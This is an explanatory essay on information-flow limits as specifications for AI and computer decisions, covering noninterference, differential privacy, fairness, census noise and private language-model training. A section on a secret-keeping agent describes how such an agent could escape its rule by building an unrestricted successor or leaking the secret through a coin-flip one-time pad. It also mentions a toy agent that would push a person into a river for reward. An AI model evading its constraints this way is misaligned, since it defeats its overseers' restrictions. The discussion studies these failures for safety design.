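# Limits on information flow as a way to specify what AI decisions may depend on

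## What it means for a decision to depend on something

An information-flow constraint is a rule that limits how far one thing, the source, may affect another, the sink, or how much anyone may infer about the source from the sink. If a bank may not use an applicant's race in deciding on a loan, race is the source and the loan decision is the sink. Similarly, an AI assistant that has seen a password may be required not to let it affect the emails it sends, and a company that has deleted a customer's record may be required to make its trained model behave as if the record had never been in the training data. These rules don't give the system a goal, so a bank can obey the rule about race whether it lends well or badly.

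Computer scientists began to write such rules down formally in the 1970s, when many users shared one large machine and wanted assurance that their files stayed private. File permissions and encryption solve only part of that problem. *Expressing Information Flow Properties* (Kozyri, Chong and Myers, 2022), a survey of four decades of this work, illustrates the rest with a social network. Alice does not want her coworkers to learn which groups she belongs to. The network can encrypt her membership list and block them from reading it. But if Alice joins a group called "Broccoli Fans" and her boss then starts seeing advertisements for broccoli, the boss can work out that somebody on the staff likes broccoli without opening the list. Alice needs a limit on everything that anyone could derive from the list, wherever that information ends up.

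Rules of this form later appeared in research on privacy, algorithmic discrimination and AI agents, often under other names. They all forbid or restrict "dependence", which has at least three relevant meanings.

### Functional, statistical and causal dependence

We can write a decision as D = f(S, U), where S is the source that the rule is meant to limit, U is everything else that goes into the decision, and f is the procedure that computes the outcome from them. Teuber and Beckert (2023), in *An Information-Flow Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness*, use this model for lending, with an applicant's group as S and the credit score as U. Any random numbers the procedure draws are also part of U.

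D functionally depends on S if changing S while holding U fixed changes D for at least one setting of U. Cohen (1977), in *Information Transmission in Computational Systems*, gave an early formal version of this under the name "strong dependency". His test takes two starting states of a computer that differ in a single variable and checks whether some other variable ends up different. One of his examples is a program with a single instruction, which copies x into b if a is true. Suppose b starts at 40 and x at 60. When a is true, b becomes 60. When a is false, the program does nothing, but anyone who sees b still at 40 learns that a was false. Cohen's definition covers this case without a special clause because it is based on comparing runs. The broccoli advertisements work the same way. If the boss would have seen them whatever Alice joined, her membership made no difference, but we can't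 tell from a single occasion whether that is so.

A decision need not depend on every input the program reads. Germany publishes a Java program for computing the wage tax that employers must deduct, and the program takes the employee's religion as an input because it also computes a church tax. Teuber and Beckert used an automatic analysis to show that religion never affects the wage tax itself in the versions for 2015 to 2023. They could not have tested every case, because the program has 35 inputs and 21 of them can be any whole number.

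Whether a decision depends on something can vary with which inputs are compared. Cohen noticed that a program that divides a by 20 and drops the remainder reveals nothing about a if a is always small enough that the answer is 0. If a can be larger, the answer reveals some information about it. In decisions about people, features also constrain one another. *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features* (2026) gives the example of a model that computes "(m and g) or (f and g)", where m and f are protected features and exactly one of them is true of each person. Changing m from true to false while f stays false can change the output, but nobody has both features false. For every person who can exist, the output equals g, so ignoring the constraint would make the model wrongly appear to depend on m. Comparing only possible people can also fail, because if the other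 features determine S, no two possible people differ in S alone and there is nothing to compare.

Statistical dependence is about what an observer can learn. D statistically depends on S if seeing D changes the odds on S. The usual measure is mutual information, the average number of bits that observing one variable reveals about the other:

I(S;D) = Σ P(s,d) · log₂ [ P(s,d) / (P(s) · P(d)) ]

The sum runs over every pair of values s and d. The fraction compares how often the pair occurs with how often it would occur if S and D were independent. If they are independent, every fraction is 1, so every logarithm is 0 and the total is 0. Otherwise the total is positive. For example, copying a 16-bit number conveys 16 bits if all its values are equally likely.

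How much a decision depends on something can matter more than whether it depends on it at all. Any useful password checker functionally depends on the password. But if the password is one of a million equally likely strings, a single guess reveals on average only about 0.00002 of the password's roughly 20 bits.

Mutual information also depends on the population, not only on the decision rule. If nearly all applicants share the same value of S, a decision that copies S reveals very little about S on average. In *Quantifying causal influences*, Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012) describe this as the difference between factual and potential influence. The measure of potential influence would be channel capacity, the largest mutual information that any distribution of S could produce.

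D causally depends on S if setting S by intervention, as in a randomized experiment, changes D. Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017), in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, use the example of a genetic disease in a mother, Ada, and her son, Byron, to show how this differs from statistical association. Learning that Byron has the disease raises the odds that Ada has it. But giving Byron the disease, if a scientist could do that, would not change whether Ada has it, because causation runs only from mother to son.

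Suppose Ada and Byron both join a health survey. Ada's genetic status then affects the survey's result by two routes, through her own answer and through Byron's. Changing only the answer on her form affects only the first route. So a causal rule has to name its variable, because "Ada's disease status" and "Ada's entry in the database" give different results.

Functional dependence is a narrow kind of causal dependence. *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (Tschantz, Datta and colleagues, 2014) proved that secret inputs interfere with public outputs exactly when they can have a causal effect on those outputs while the other inputs stay fixed. Outsiders can therefore look for dependence by experiment, without the program's code. In a study the paper cites, Sweeney typed names into search boxes on the websites of Google and Reuters, and characteristically black names brought up more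 advertisements containing the word "arrested" than characteristically white names did. Because Sweeney controlled what went into the search box, the experiment tests directly whether the advertisements depend on the name, but it tests for dependence on race only through the link between names and race.

### Two examples where they come apart

Let S and U be independent fair coin flips, recorded as 0 or 1, and let D = S XOR U, so D is 1 when S and U differ and 0 when they match. The four combinations of S and U are equally likely. For either value of D, S is 0 in one combination and 1 in the other, so someone who sees only D learns nothing about S. Every fraction in the formula is (1/4) / (1/2 × 1/2) = 1, so the mutual information is 0 bits.

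Yet flipping S always flips D, whatever the value of U, and someone who knows U can work out S from D, gaining one full bit of information. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) treats XOR as the canonical case of information provided by a combination of inputs but by neither input alone. Even an experiment can miss this dependence. If an experimenter sets S to 1 and leaves U random, D is still 1 half the time, the same as when S is 0. As Janzing and colleagues point out, the effect appears for each fixed value of U but vanishes when averaged over U.

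Whether this is a problem depends on what the rule was for. A one-time pad encrypts a message by XORing it with a random key, and the encrypted text reveals nothing about the message as long as the key stays secret. The same function looks much worse in lending. Teuber and Beckert describe a program that takes a group label and a second input, each with two possible values, and returns "yes" exactly when they match. Both groups get the same approval rate, so an auditor who counts approvals finds nothing wrong. But every applicant would have received the opposite answer with the other group label.

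Now let D = U, where S is again a fair coin flip and U matches it 90% of the time. The rule never reads S, so there is no functional dependence at all. U is what people who study discrimination call a proxy, a permitted input that carries information about a forbidden one. S and D agree on 0 with probability 0.45, agree on 1 with probability 0.45, and disagree in each of the two possible ways with probability 0.05. The formula gives

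I(S;D) = 0.9 · log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 · log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.53 bits.

MacKay (2003), in *Introduction to Information Theory*, gets the same figure for the capacity of a disk drive that flips 10% of its bits. A leak of about half a bit is larger than it sounds, because someone guessing S from D is right nine times in ten, compared with one in two without D. Combining proxies reveals even more about S. Storing each bit three times on MacKay's drive and taking a majority vote cuts the error from 10% to about 3%, and a majority vote of three proxies that each match S 90% of the time would do the same if their errors were independent.

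Whether D causally depends on S here depends on why U matches S. If S causes U, then setting S changes U and therefore D. Teuber and Beckert give an invented insurance model of this kind, in which a car's engine power is three times the driver's gender (coded 0 or 1) plus eight times the driver's aggressiveness. An insurer that looks only at engine power never reads gender, but setting gender to its other value changes the engine power and can change the premium. If a third factor instead causes both S and U, then setting S does not change D. The 0.53 bits are the same in both cases, so no amount of data on S and D alone can distinguish them.

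An auditor needs different evidence for each of the three notions. To test for functional dependence, the auditor needs either the rule or enough control over its inputs to experiment, and must decide which inputs are possible. To measure mutual information, the auditor must also know the population the rule is applied to. Testing for causal dependence on a fact about a person, rather than on a database entry, requires a model of how that fact shapes the rest of the person's data, and people can reasonably disagree about the model.

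### Where a limit can sit

The lender's rule about race restricts what goes into a decision, while the assistant's rule about the password restricts what a decision reveals. A similar rule can restrict what a decision changes in the world. A limit can also apply to the objective, the quantity a system tries to maximize, by restricting which effects of a decision count towards it.

The objective is treated separately because an agent can have a reason to respond to something without having a reason to control it. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) say that an agent has a response incentive when changes in a variable affect the optimal decision, and an instrumental control incentive when the agent can affect its own payoff through that variable. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) applies both ideas to unfair decisions and to manipulation.

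*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) illustrates the difference with a toy problem. A person is standing on a short path. The agent can take a long path for a small reward, or push the person into the river and take the short one. An agent that simply maximizes reward pushes the person. Hiding the person's position would not help much, since the agent could no longer tell when the short path was free. The paper instead proposes having the agent evaluate its plans as if pushing the person would leave them where they are. Pushing then gains the agent nothing, so it takes the long path. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent still notices and uses the short path.

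Six requirements from different fields fit the pattern of source, sink and permitted flow:

| Requirement | Source | Sink | Permitted flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noninterference | Secret inputs | What an observer sees | None |
| Secret-keeping | A secret such as a password | What an observer knows after seeing the output | A small leak or a stated exception, such as whether a guess was right |
| Differential privacy | One person's record | The probability of each output | A change by at most a fixed factor, apart from a small allowed error |
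| Fairness | A protected attribute such as race or sex | A decision about a person | None, or only along routes that people accept as legitimate |
| Machine unlearning | Data or knowledge that a model should lose | The trained model's behavior | None, or too little to distinguish the model from one that never had it |
| Impact penalty | An AI agent's actions | The state of the world, relative to a baseline | Any amount, at a price |

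With an impact penalty, the AI system is the source of the influence, whereas in most of the other rows it receives the influence. Sources of influence can also interact. *Position* (2025), a paper on machine unlearning and regulation, warns that making a model forget some records can expose information about the records that remain.

There are five main views on how to define such limits. One, from computer security, is that forbidden information must make no difference to what an observer sees. A second, from privacy research, is that a small influence is acceptable if it has been measured and bounded. A third, common in work on fairness, is to forbid only some of the routes by which a trait such as race can reach a decision about a person. A fourth, held by some researchers on AI agents, is to let an agent observe freely but have it ignore certain routes by which its actions advance its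 objective. The fifth, known as contextual integrity, is that whether a flow is right depends on the setting in which people shared the information and on the task at hand. Critics of all five argue that hiding information is the wrong remedy.

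## The view that forbidden information must make no difference at all

The strictest way to limit a flow is to require that changing the source never changes the sink. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) gave this requirement its standard name, noninterference. The paper deals with computers shared by people with different security clearances. Under its definition, one group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees.

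They model the system as a machine that takes commands from its users one at a time. Each command may change the machine's state, and the state determines what each user sees. Take any sequence of commands w and delete every command that came from group G, which leaves a shorter sequence p(w). Group G does not interfere with user u if

out(u, w) = out(u, p(w)) for every possible sequence w,

where out(u, w) is what u sees after the machine has carried out w. The same test works for a set of commands instead of a group of users. Suppose the commands that create, change and delete a certain file must not interfere with u, and the file did not exist at the start. Then u must go on getting the answer that there is no such file, whatever anyone has since done to it. Even the reply "access denied" would break the rule if it appeared only once the file existed.

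Kozyri and colleagues give a version in terms of inputs. Two runs with the same public inputs must have the same public outputs, however much their secret inputs differ. For a decision D = f(S, U), that means f(s, u) = f(s′, u) for every s, s′ and u, so D does not functionally depend on S. The original version deletes commands, so it protects what secret users do but not a secret already in the machine at the start. The input version covers both, as long as the stored secret counts as an input.

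The best argument for such a strict rule is that it needs few assumptions. A designer doesn't have to estimate how likely each secret is or what an attacker already knows. The XOR decision passes a test of mutual information but fails this one. The designer also doesn't have to list the ways a secret could leak, since the rule covers any route that ends in something the observer sees. The rule is also short. In a military system with ranked clearances, the whole policy is that users at any level must not interfere with users at lower levels. SRI credits the theory with giving such policies a formal basis, along with the methods for verifying systems built to follow them.

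The guarantee covers only outputs that are in the model. Goguen and Meseguer accept that users may also get information outside the system, and they don't try to describe how. If the model leaves out how long a reply takes, a proof of noninterference doesn't rule out a leak through timing.

### What testing and proof can establish

Engineers can check many requirements one run at a time. If a rule forbids opening a certain file, a single run in which somebody opens it shows that the system breaks the rule. One run is not enough to check noninterference. In the broccoli example, we also need to know whether the boss would have seen the advertisements anyway. Clarkson and Schneider (2008) named this wider kind of requirement in *Hyperproperties*. A hyperproperty is a set of acceptable systems, each represented by all of its possible runs, whereas an ordinary property is a set of acceptable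 runs. A limit on average response time is another example of a hyperproperty, because nobody can work out an average over all runs from just one.

In a deterministic system, a tester can expose a violation with just two runs that have the same public inputs but different secrets and produce different public outputs. To do this, the tester must be able to set the secret while holding everything else fixed. If the outputs match, there may still be a violation in the untested cases. With a million possible passwords, covering just one public input takes a million runs. In *Hypertesting*, Kinder argued for automating this kind of search when methods for it were still at an early stage. Tools for finding ordinary bugs were already well established, and developers found them much easier to use than proof systems.

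A proof can cover every case at once. The usual method, called self-composition, is to take two copies of the program, give both the same public inputs, let their secrets differ, and prove that their public outputs always match. The two copies together form one larger program, and "the outputs match" is an ordinary property of each of its runs. According to CPS-VO's *Verification of Hyperproperties* (2014), a summary of a research project that Clarkson led, the method works for any requirement whose violations always show up in some fixed number of runs. In *Verifying Hyperproperties with Temporal Logic of Actions (TLA)*, Schneider describes extending it to a larger class of requirements, using a logic whose tools engineers already apply to high-level designs of industrial systems.

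Kozyri and colleagues note that the general problem is undecidable, meaning no automatic method can give the right answer for every program, so practical checkers are cautious and reject some secure programs. For example, a simple checker may reject a program that prints a secret number minus itself, although the output is always 0.

### Nondeterministic systems

Two runs of the same system with the same inputs can also differ by chance, or because the designers left a choice open. Requiring identical outputs is then too strict. Researchers have instead asked whether what the observer sees is compatible with every possible secret. *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) compares several such definitions, including generalized noninterference, which Daryl McCullough introduced. It requires that, for any two runs, the system has some run that combines the secret inputs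 of the first with everything the observer does and sees in the second.

A violation is now a run that cannot happen, which makes testing much harder. A combination that never turns up may be impossible or may just not have come up yet.

The property can also be lost when engineers refine a loose design, because each refinement removes some of the possible runs. McLean starts from a system that can give any output in response to any input. It is secure, because every output is compatible with every secret. A refinement could keep only the runs in which each public output repeats the previous secret input. The original system allowed all of these runs, but the refined one publishes each secret one step late. Kestrel Institute's *Hyperproperties Project* describes the general problem, which is that a hyperproperty may hold for a set of runs but fail for a subset. The deterministic rule survives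 refinement, because if every pair of runs with the same public inputs agrees, every remaining pair still agrees after some runs are removed.

Connecting secure components can also break the property. *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) addresses this problem, and McLean analyzes an example of McCullough's in detail. Two nearly identical components receive secret requests and answer each one with a secret reply. When an ordinary user sends "cancel", work stops. A component with no request waiting may then report "nothing to cancel", but it doesn't have to. Each component satisfies generalized noninterference on its own. The report can appear after any number of secret requests, since the component may have answered them all, and it can be absent even if there were no requests, since it is optional.

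If the two components are connected so that each one's secret replies become the other's secret requests, a single request keeps passing between them. Whenever the order to cancel arrives, the request is waiting in one of the two. If both output "nothing to cancel", the observer knows there was no secret request.

McLean also calculates how much this reveals. Suppose a component with nothing waiting makes its report half the time, and each component alone is so fast that nothing is ever waiting. Then neither leaks anything by itself. Once they are connected, both report a quarter of the time if there was no secret request, and never if there was one. A malicious program on the secret side could use that difference to send messages out. McLean puts the capacity of this channel at about 0.17 bits per symbol, although the stated probabilities give something closer to 0.16.

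The loop causes the problem, since McLean shows that generalized noninterference still holds when one system feeds another and nothing comes back. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995), in *The composability of non-interference*, proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference is preserved under composition without feedback, and gave a method for preserving it when there is feedback. Another approach is to require a stronger property from the start. McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, defends restrictiveness, which still holds after secure systems are hooked together. McLean prefers separability, a simpler property requiring that all the secret activity of any run be able to occur alongside all the public activity of any other. But under separability, public events may not affect secret ones, so a system could not, for instance, log public activity in an audit file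 and send that file out on a secret channel.

### An agent that keeps a secret

In all this work, the designers decide how the system behaves and then check it. *Policy restrictions and Secret keeping AI* (Hobson 2021), a forum post its author calls a rough draft, applies the strict idea to an agent that chooses its own behavior in pursuit of a goal. A policy here assigns a probability to each action in each possible world. Hobson first excludes physically impossible policies, such as those that respond to facts the agent will never find out. The secrecy rule then excludes more policies, and the agent follows whichever remaining one best serves its goal on average.

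The post requires the agent's distribution of actions to be the same for every value of the secret. If S is the secret and A is the action, that means

P(A = a | S = s) = P(A = a | S = s′) for every action a and all values s and s′.

The probabilities come from the agent's prior, which is the set of worlds it initially considers possible, each with a weight. The condition is equivalent to zero mutual information between the secret S and the actions A, written I(S;A) = 0, so someone who shares the agent's prior and sees only its actions learns nothing about the secret.

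If the secret is a password, the agent can't use it even after watching someone type it in. It must also act as if it didn't know that people often use their dog's name as a password. Hobson suggests larger secrets as well. An agent that has to keep a detailed understanding of network protocols secret can't hack, and one that has to keep human psychology secret can't brainwash people. This approach is attractive because nobody has to hide anything from the agent or list the harmful things it could do with the knowledge.

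Hobson then describes several ways the idea fails, one of which concerns the prior. Suppose the secret is the design of a new superweapon, and most of the weight in the prior is on worlds with completely different physics, where the weapon would work on different principles. If the agent shows that it knows basic physics, it reveals which kind of world this is, and so something about the weapon. It therefore has to act as if it didn't know basic physics. This failure arises because the strange worlds have most of the weight. If they had little, they would matter less, because the agent could accept doing badly in them and carry on as normal in the rest.

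In another example, a burglar faces a door with a three-digit combination lock. In every world in the prior, the burglar tries the numbers from 0 to 500 in order, stops on getting in, and gives up if none of them works. So the burglar is in the house exactly when the combination is 500 or less. If the agent calls the police only when there is a burglar inside, the call reveals which half of the range the combination is in, about one of its ten bits. The rule forbids this, so the agent may call every night, never, or at random, but its decision may not depend on whether the burglar is inside.

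Hobson points out that adding worlds to the prior would solve this. If the burglar is equally likely to start at 999 and work down to 501, a burglar in the house is no longer evidence about the combination, so the agent may call the police, but it still may not tell them which order the burglar used. Only the agent's assumptions about burglars have changed, not the actual house or lock. Goguen and Meseguer's definition contains no probabilities, so no such assumption could matter under it.

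The rule also fails because it gives the agent a reason to get rid of it. If the agent gets the chance to rewrite itself, and the secret has nothing to do with programming, it can build a successor without the restriction. The rule allows this because the agent would make the same decision whatever the secret turned out to be. The successor doesn't yet know the secret but is free to learn and use it.

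The rule allows this because it covers only the agent's own actions, not their consequences. For the same reason, it allows much simpler actions. An agent could instruct a mail program to send the contents of the password file to a stranger, and the instruction would be identical for every password. Noninterference would forbid this if the model included the stranger's inbox, since it applies to what observers see as well as what the agent does.

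Hobson later edited the post to add what may be the most serious problem. The agent can flip a coin in public for each bit of the password, XOR the flips with the password, and write down the result. The coin flips act as the key of a one-time pad, so anyone who watched them can recover the password from what the agent wrote. Adding a source of randomness to the agent's input and an XOR to its output would turn it back into an ordinary agent with no secrecy rule.

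As a tentative repair, Hobson requires that the output carry no information about the secret "even when conditioned on an arbitrary function of the input", that is, I(S; A | g) = 0 for every function g of the input. If g returns the coin flips, then g and the written string together determine the password, so the repaired rule forbids the trick.

The wording should restrict g to functions of the part of the input other than the secret. Suppose the agent knows a one-bit secret S and an unrelated coin flip U, and announces U, which should be harmless. If g may be any function of the whole input, it can be S XOR U, and anyone who knows g and hears U can work out S. Read literally, the repair would therefore forbid almost any use of ordinary information.

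With that restriction, if g is all of the rest of the input, U, the condition requires that, for each fixed U, the distribution of actions is the same for every secret value possible alongside it. That is functional independence, apart from cases with probability zero and the agent's own random choices. If g is a constant, it carries no information, and the condition is the same as the original one. Requiring the condition for every g therefore keeps the statistical rule and adds a functional one.

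It might be better to keep only the functional rule, since the agent could then call the police. Once we hold the burglar's presence fixed, the combination makes no further difference to the call. But the agent could also guess that the password is the dog's name, because the dog's name is a permitted input. A rule that forbids the guess also forbids the call, since both use permitted facts that are evidence about the secret.

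Hobson also suggests making the secret a random number generated for the purpose, which seems to avoid the problems with the prior. If the number stays in a vault, or if someone deletes it, the agent behaves like an ordinary one. If people change something according to the number, that thing becomes partly invisible to the agent. This could be useful, but it doesn't help with human psychology, which affects nearly everything people do. An agent whose actions must reveal nothing about psychology would have to treat most human behavior the way it treats the burglar.

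### The password checker

The main objection to the strict view is that useful systems often have to reveal some forbidden information. Any correct password checker violates noninterference, since its reply has to depend on the stored password. The rule makes no exception for small leaks, so the checker fails however little a single guess reveals. Noninterference also rules out posting an encrypted message, since for a fixed key the encrypted text changes with the message.

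Defenders of the strict view can reply that exceptions are fine if they are written down. For the password checker, the exception is whether the guess was right, so the rule compares only pairs of runs in which the guess is right in both or wrong in both. Within each pair, nothing else about the password may make a difference. Security researchers call this kind of stated release declassification.

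Goguen and Meseguer's framework allows exceptions. A policy can require that two groups communicate only through a named set of commands, or that a restriction apply only under stated conditions. But they objected to the "trusted process", a part of the system with general permission to break the security policy. They thought it unnecessarily dangerous to let any part of a system act without restriction, and wanted designers to specify exactly how such a part may interact with the rest and then verify that it keeps to those limits.

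An explicit exception is easier to inspect than a trusted process. But Goguen and Meseguer say their approach does not deal with people who infer forbidden information from information they are allowed to have. If a password is one of a million equally likely possibilities, someone who can keep guessing will find it after about half a million tries on average, and the exception permits the checker's reply to every guess. To prevent this, the designer has to limit the number of guesses, which means deciding how much leakage is acceptable.

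## The view that a small, measured influence is acceptable

A designer who limits the number of password guesses has accepted some leakage and has to decide how much. Privacy researchers faced the same decision with statistics about people, where a rule of zero influence is useless. If a health survey had to publish the same result whatever any one person put on the form, we could replace all the forms, one at a time, without changing the result. The survey would therefore publish the same figures about every population.

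Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and others introduced in 2006, lets each record have a small effect and puts a number on it. Let M be a procedure that turns a database into an output, usually with the help of random numbers. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set of outputs O,

P(M(D) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ O) + δ.

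If ε and δ are both 0, the record has no effect on any probability, which is the strict rule. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0, the record can change any probability by a factor of at most about 1.1.

The term δ allows for a small chance that the factor doesn't hold. It has to be tiny, because a procedure that publishes the whole database with probability δ, and otherwise publishes nothing, satisfies the definition. Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* that a guarantee stated only as a pair (ε, δ) can't rule out this kind of failure when δ is above 0, even if the procedure itself never fails this way.

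### Randomized response

An old survey method shows how this works. Suppose a researcher wants to know how many people have cheated on their taxes. Each person flips a coin in private and tells the truth if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they flip again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth is. Each person therefore gives the true answer with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4.

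A cheat says "yes" with probability 3/4 and an honest taxpayer with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, and it is also 3 for the answer "no", so e^ε = 3 and ε = ln 3, or about 1.1, with δ = 0. An answer can multiply the odds that someone cheated by at most 3. If the researcher thought the chance was 50%, a "yes" raises it to 75%. If the researcher thought it was 1%, a "yes" raises it only to about 3%. Starting from 50%, the mutual information between the truth and the answer is

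0.75 · log₂ 1.5 + 0.25 · log₂ 0.5 ≈ 0.19 bits.

The researcher can still learn about the whole group. If 30% of people have cheated, about 40% will say "yes", and subtracting 25 points and doubling the result gives back 30%. This estimate is less precise than one from direct, truthful answers: with 10,000 people, its standard error is about 1 percentage point, compared with just under half a point. Matching that precision would take between four and five times as many people.

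The protection weakens if the researcher asks again. Two "yes" answers with fresh coin flips are nine times as likely from someone who cheated as from someone who didn't. They raise a 50% estimate that the person cheated to 90%, and five "yes" answers raise it above 99%. In general, the values of ε for successive releases add up, and so do the values of δ. Organizations therefore set a privacy budget, which limits the total across all their releases. In the survey, the researcher can simply keep each person's first noisy answer and reuse it, which uses no more of the budget.

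The bound also grows with the number of records that differ between two databases. When δ is 0, changing one record multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, so changing k records multiplies it by at most e^(kε). With ε = 0.1, that factor is about 1.5 for a family of four and about 22,000 for a hundred people. The guarantee would hardly be useful if the bound didn't grow, since a survey's results should reflect a change in a hundred people's answers.

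### What the guarantee permits

Suppose a survey finds that smoking raises the risk of lung cancer, and an insurer who knows that Ada smokes raises her premium. The survey's finding costs Ada money and lets the insurer infer something about her health, but it would have done so even if she had refused to take part. Differential privacy limits only the effect of her own record, so it permits this inference by design. Defenders think this is the right limit, since medical research would be impossible if nobody could learn a general fact that applies to its subjects.

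Still, it makes sense to require that nobody learn anything about Ada's health from the survey, and differential privacy doesn't meet that requirement. The guarantee is also too weak for a secret that appears in many records. If a company's unreleased product is the subject of 500 internal emails and each email counts as one record, a model can learn all about the product while depending very little on any single email.

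The guarantee is too strong where one record ought to matter. A bank's assistant must use a customer's record to tell them their balance. A system that monitors drug safety should probably react to a single well-documented death.

### Choosing ε for the 2020 census

The definition leaves open how large ε may be. The US Census Bureau had to choose a value for the 2020 census, whose figures determine electoral districts and the allocation of public money. From 1990 to 2010, the Bureau protected people's privacy by swapping some records, according to *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (2022). For 2020, it adopted differential privacy and added random noise to its tables.

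According to *Escalation of Commitment* (2024), a critical history of the project, the Bureau began with ε = 4.2 and ended with 39.91 for data on individuals' demographics. It announced ε = 19.61, with δ = 10⁻¹⁰, for the data used to draw districts. Since e^19.61 is about 330 million, this looks like almost no protection. Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, had earlier said of an Apple product that "anything much bigger than one is not a very reassuring guarantee."

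The figure of 19.61 makes the guarantee look weaker than it is. The Bureau tracked privacy loss using a variant of differential privacy suited to Gaussian noise, then converted the result to ε and δ for publication. Terada and colleagues used the original guarantee to calculate how well an attacker could tell from the tables which of two databases, differing in one record, the Bureau had used. For an attacker who accepts a 1% false alarm rate, the guarantee is as strong as pure differential privacy (δ = 0) at ε = 4.25. By their formula, such an attacker can detect the difference at most about 70% of the time, whereas the published ε and δ would allow nearly 100%.

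If the attacker accepts false alarms 5% of the time, the equivalent ε is 2.94 and the detection rate is at most about 95%. At 10%, the equivalent ε is 3.18 and the maximum is about 96%. The guarantee is much better than the headline number but still rather loose. These limits apply to the best possible attack, and real attackers may detect far less.

The noise also had political opponents. Georgetown CCF's *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) reports that on June 4, 2026, the Commerce Department banned "noise infusion" in all Census Bureau data products, effective immediately and without public comment. The Census Project's *Standard Deviations* (2026) reports that the Bureau's leaders take the ban to include differential privacy and the older method of record swapping. *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, by the privacy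 researcher Damien Desfontaines, reproduces the order, which requires the Bureau to publish coarser categories instead and to withhold figures only as a last resort.

Coarser figures can still reveal private information. If one exact table covers a town and another covers the same town minus one household, anyone can subtract one from the other to get that household's figures. The Bureau can look for such pairs, but coarsening by itself doesn't measure how much people could learn by combining tables. It also removes some information entirely. Officials confirmed at a conference in August that the Bureau would stop publishing entire data sets, according to attendees' notes cited in Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*.

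### Language models trained with differential privacy

The output of a private procedure can also be a trained model. Ordinary training repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters to fit batches of examples. The private version limits how much any one example can contribute to each adjustment, then adds random noise to the combined contributions.

In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) used this method to train a Google language model with a billion parameters from scratch. The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). The team used very large batches, averaging about 518,000 sequences, because the noise matters less when it is spread over more examples.

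To test for memorization, the team took about a million passages from the training data, gave the model 50 tokens of each, and checked whether it produced the next 50. They found no memorized passages, even when they counted near copies. Every version of Gemma trained without differential privacy had memorized some.

Private training made VaultGemma much less capable. It scored 11% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, while Gemma 3, an ordinary model of about the same size, scored 40% and GPT-2, from 2019, scored 6%. On an easy science test, the three models scored 52%, 71% and 51% respectively. The team says private training now gives about the same performance as ordinary training did five years earlier. According to *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026), VaultGemma was still the only public language model pretrained this way in May 2026, so there is little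 public evidence on how the method would work for models of the size that leading companies now build.

The guarantee also weakens when text is repeated, because it protects individual sequences and counts each copy as a separate record. The team included some documents up to seven times. The factor in the guarantee is e², or about 7, for one sequence, but e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, for seven copies. The model may well not learn a phone number that appears in many places, but the guarantee does very little to ensure that.

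*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite problem, that private training also removes facts nobody wanted to protect. The researchers asked models to write encyclopedia articles from titles and used another model to check each claim against the real article. On science topics, the checker judged 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3. GPT-2 XL scored 39.1%, even though its training ended before the real articles existed and VaultGemma's training data probably included them.

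They also trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places, and varied how often each fact appeared. Without noise, a pretrained GPT-2 learned facts that appeared once per pass through the data. With ε = 30, it needed 60 repetitions per pass. With ε of 13 or less, it learned nothing even at 60 repetitions per pass, which is 900 over the whole run.

Those thresholds shouldn't be applied directly to a large training run. VaultGemma learned some facts with a much smaller ε, presumably because its batches were so big. But losing some facts is hard to avoid, because the guarantee treats a fact and a secret the same way if each appears in only one record. The models also made false statements in place of the missing facts.

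### The chance of guessing a secret

For a single secret, such as a password, security researchers in the field of quantitative information flow often use a more direct measure, the chance that an observer guesses the secret in one try. If V is that chance before the observer sees the output and V′ is the average chance afterwards, the leakage in bits is log₂(V′/V).

Teuber and Beckert work through a password that is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3. At first the attacker has a 1/3 chance. The attacker then enters one guess and sees whether it was right. With probability 1/3 it was, and the attacker knows the password. With probability 2/3 it was wrong, and the attacker must choose between the other two. The chance of naming the password is now

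1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3.

It has doubled, so the leakage is 1 bit. The mutual information is similar, at about 0.92 bits.

With a million possible passwords, one check raises the attacker's chance from one in a million to two in a million. The leakage is again 1 bit, but the mutual information is close to zero. A designer who looked only at the 1 bit might worry needlessly, since the attacker's chance is still very small. It helps to report V′ as well as the ratio.

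Geoffrey Smith argued in 2009 that the error in the other direction is worse, because an average such as mutual information can hide rare but total disclosures. He compared two programs that handle a secret 64-bit number. The first prints the whole secret if it is divisible by 8 and otherwise prints 1. The second always prints the last 9 bits. The mutual information is about 8.2 bits for the first program and 9 bits for the second, so the first is slightly safer by that measure. But an attacker who sees the first program's output learns the entire secret one time in eight. An attacker who sees the second program's output still has to guess the other 55 bits, and will succeed about once in 36 quadrillion tries.

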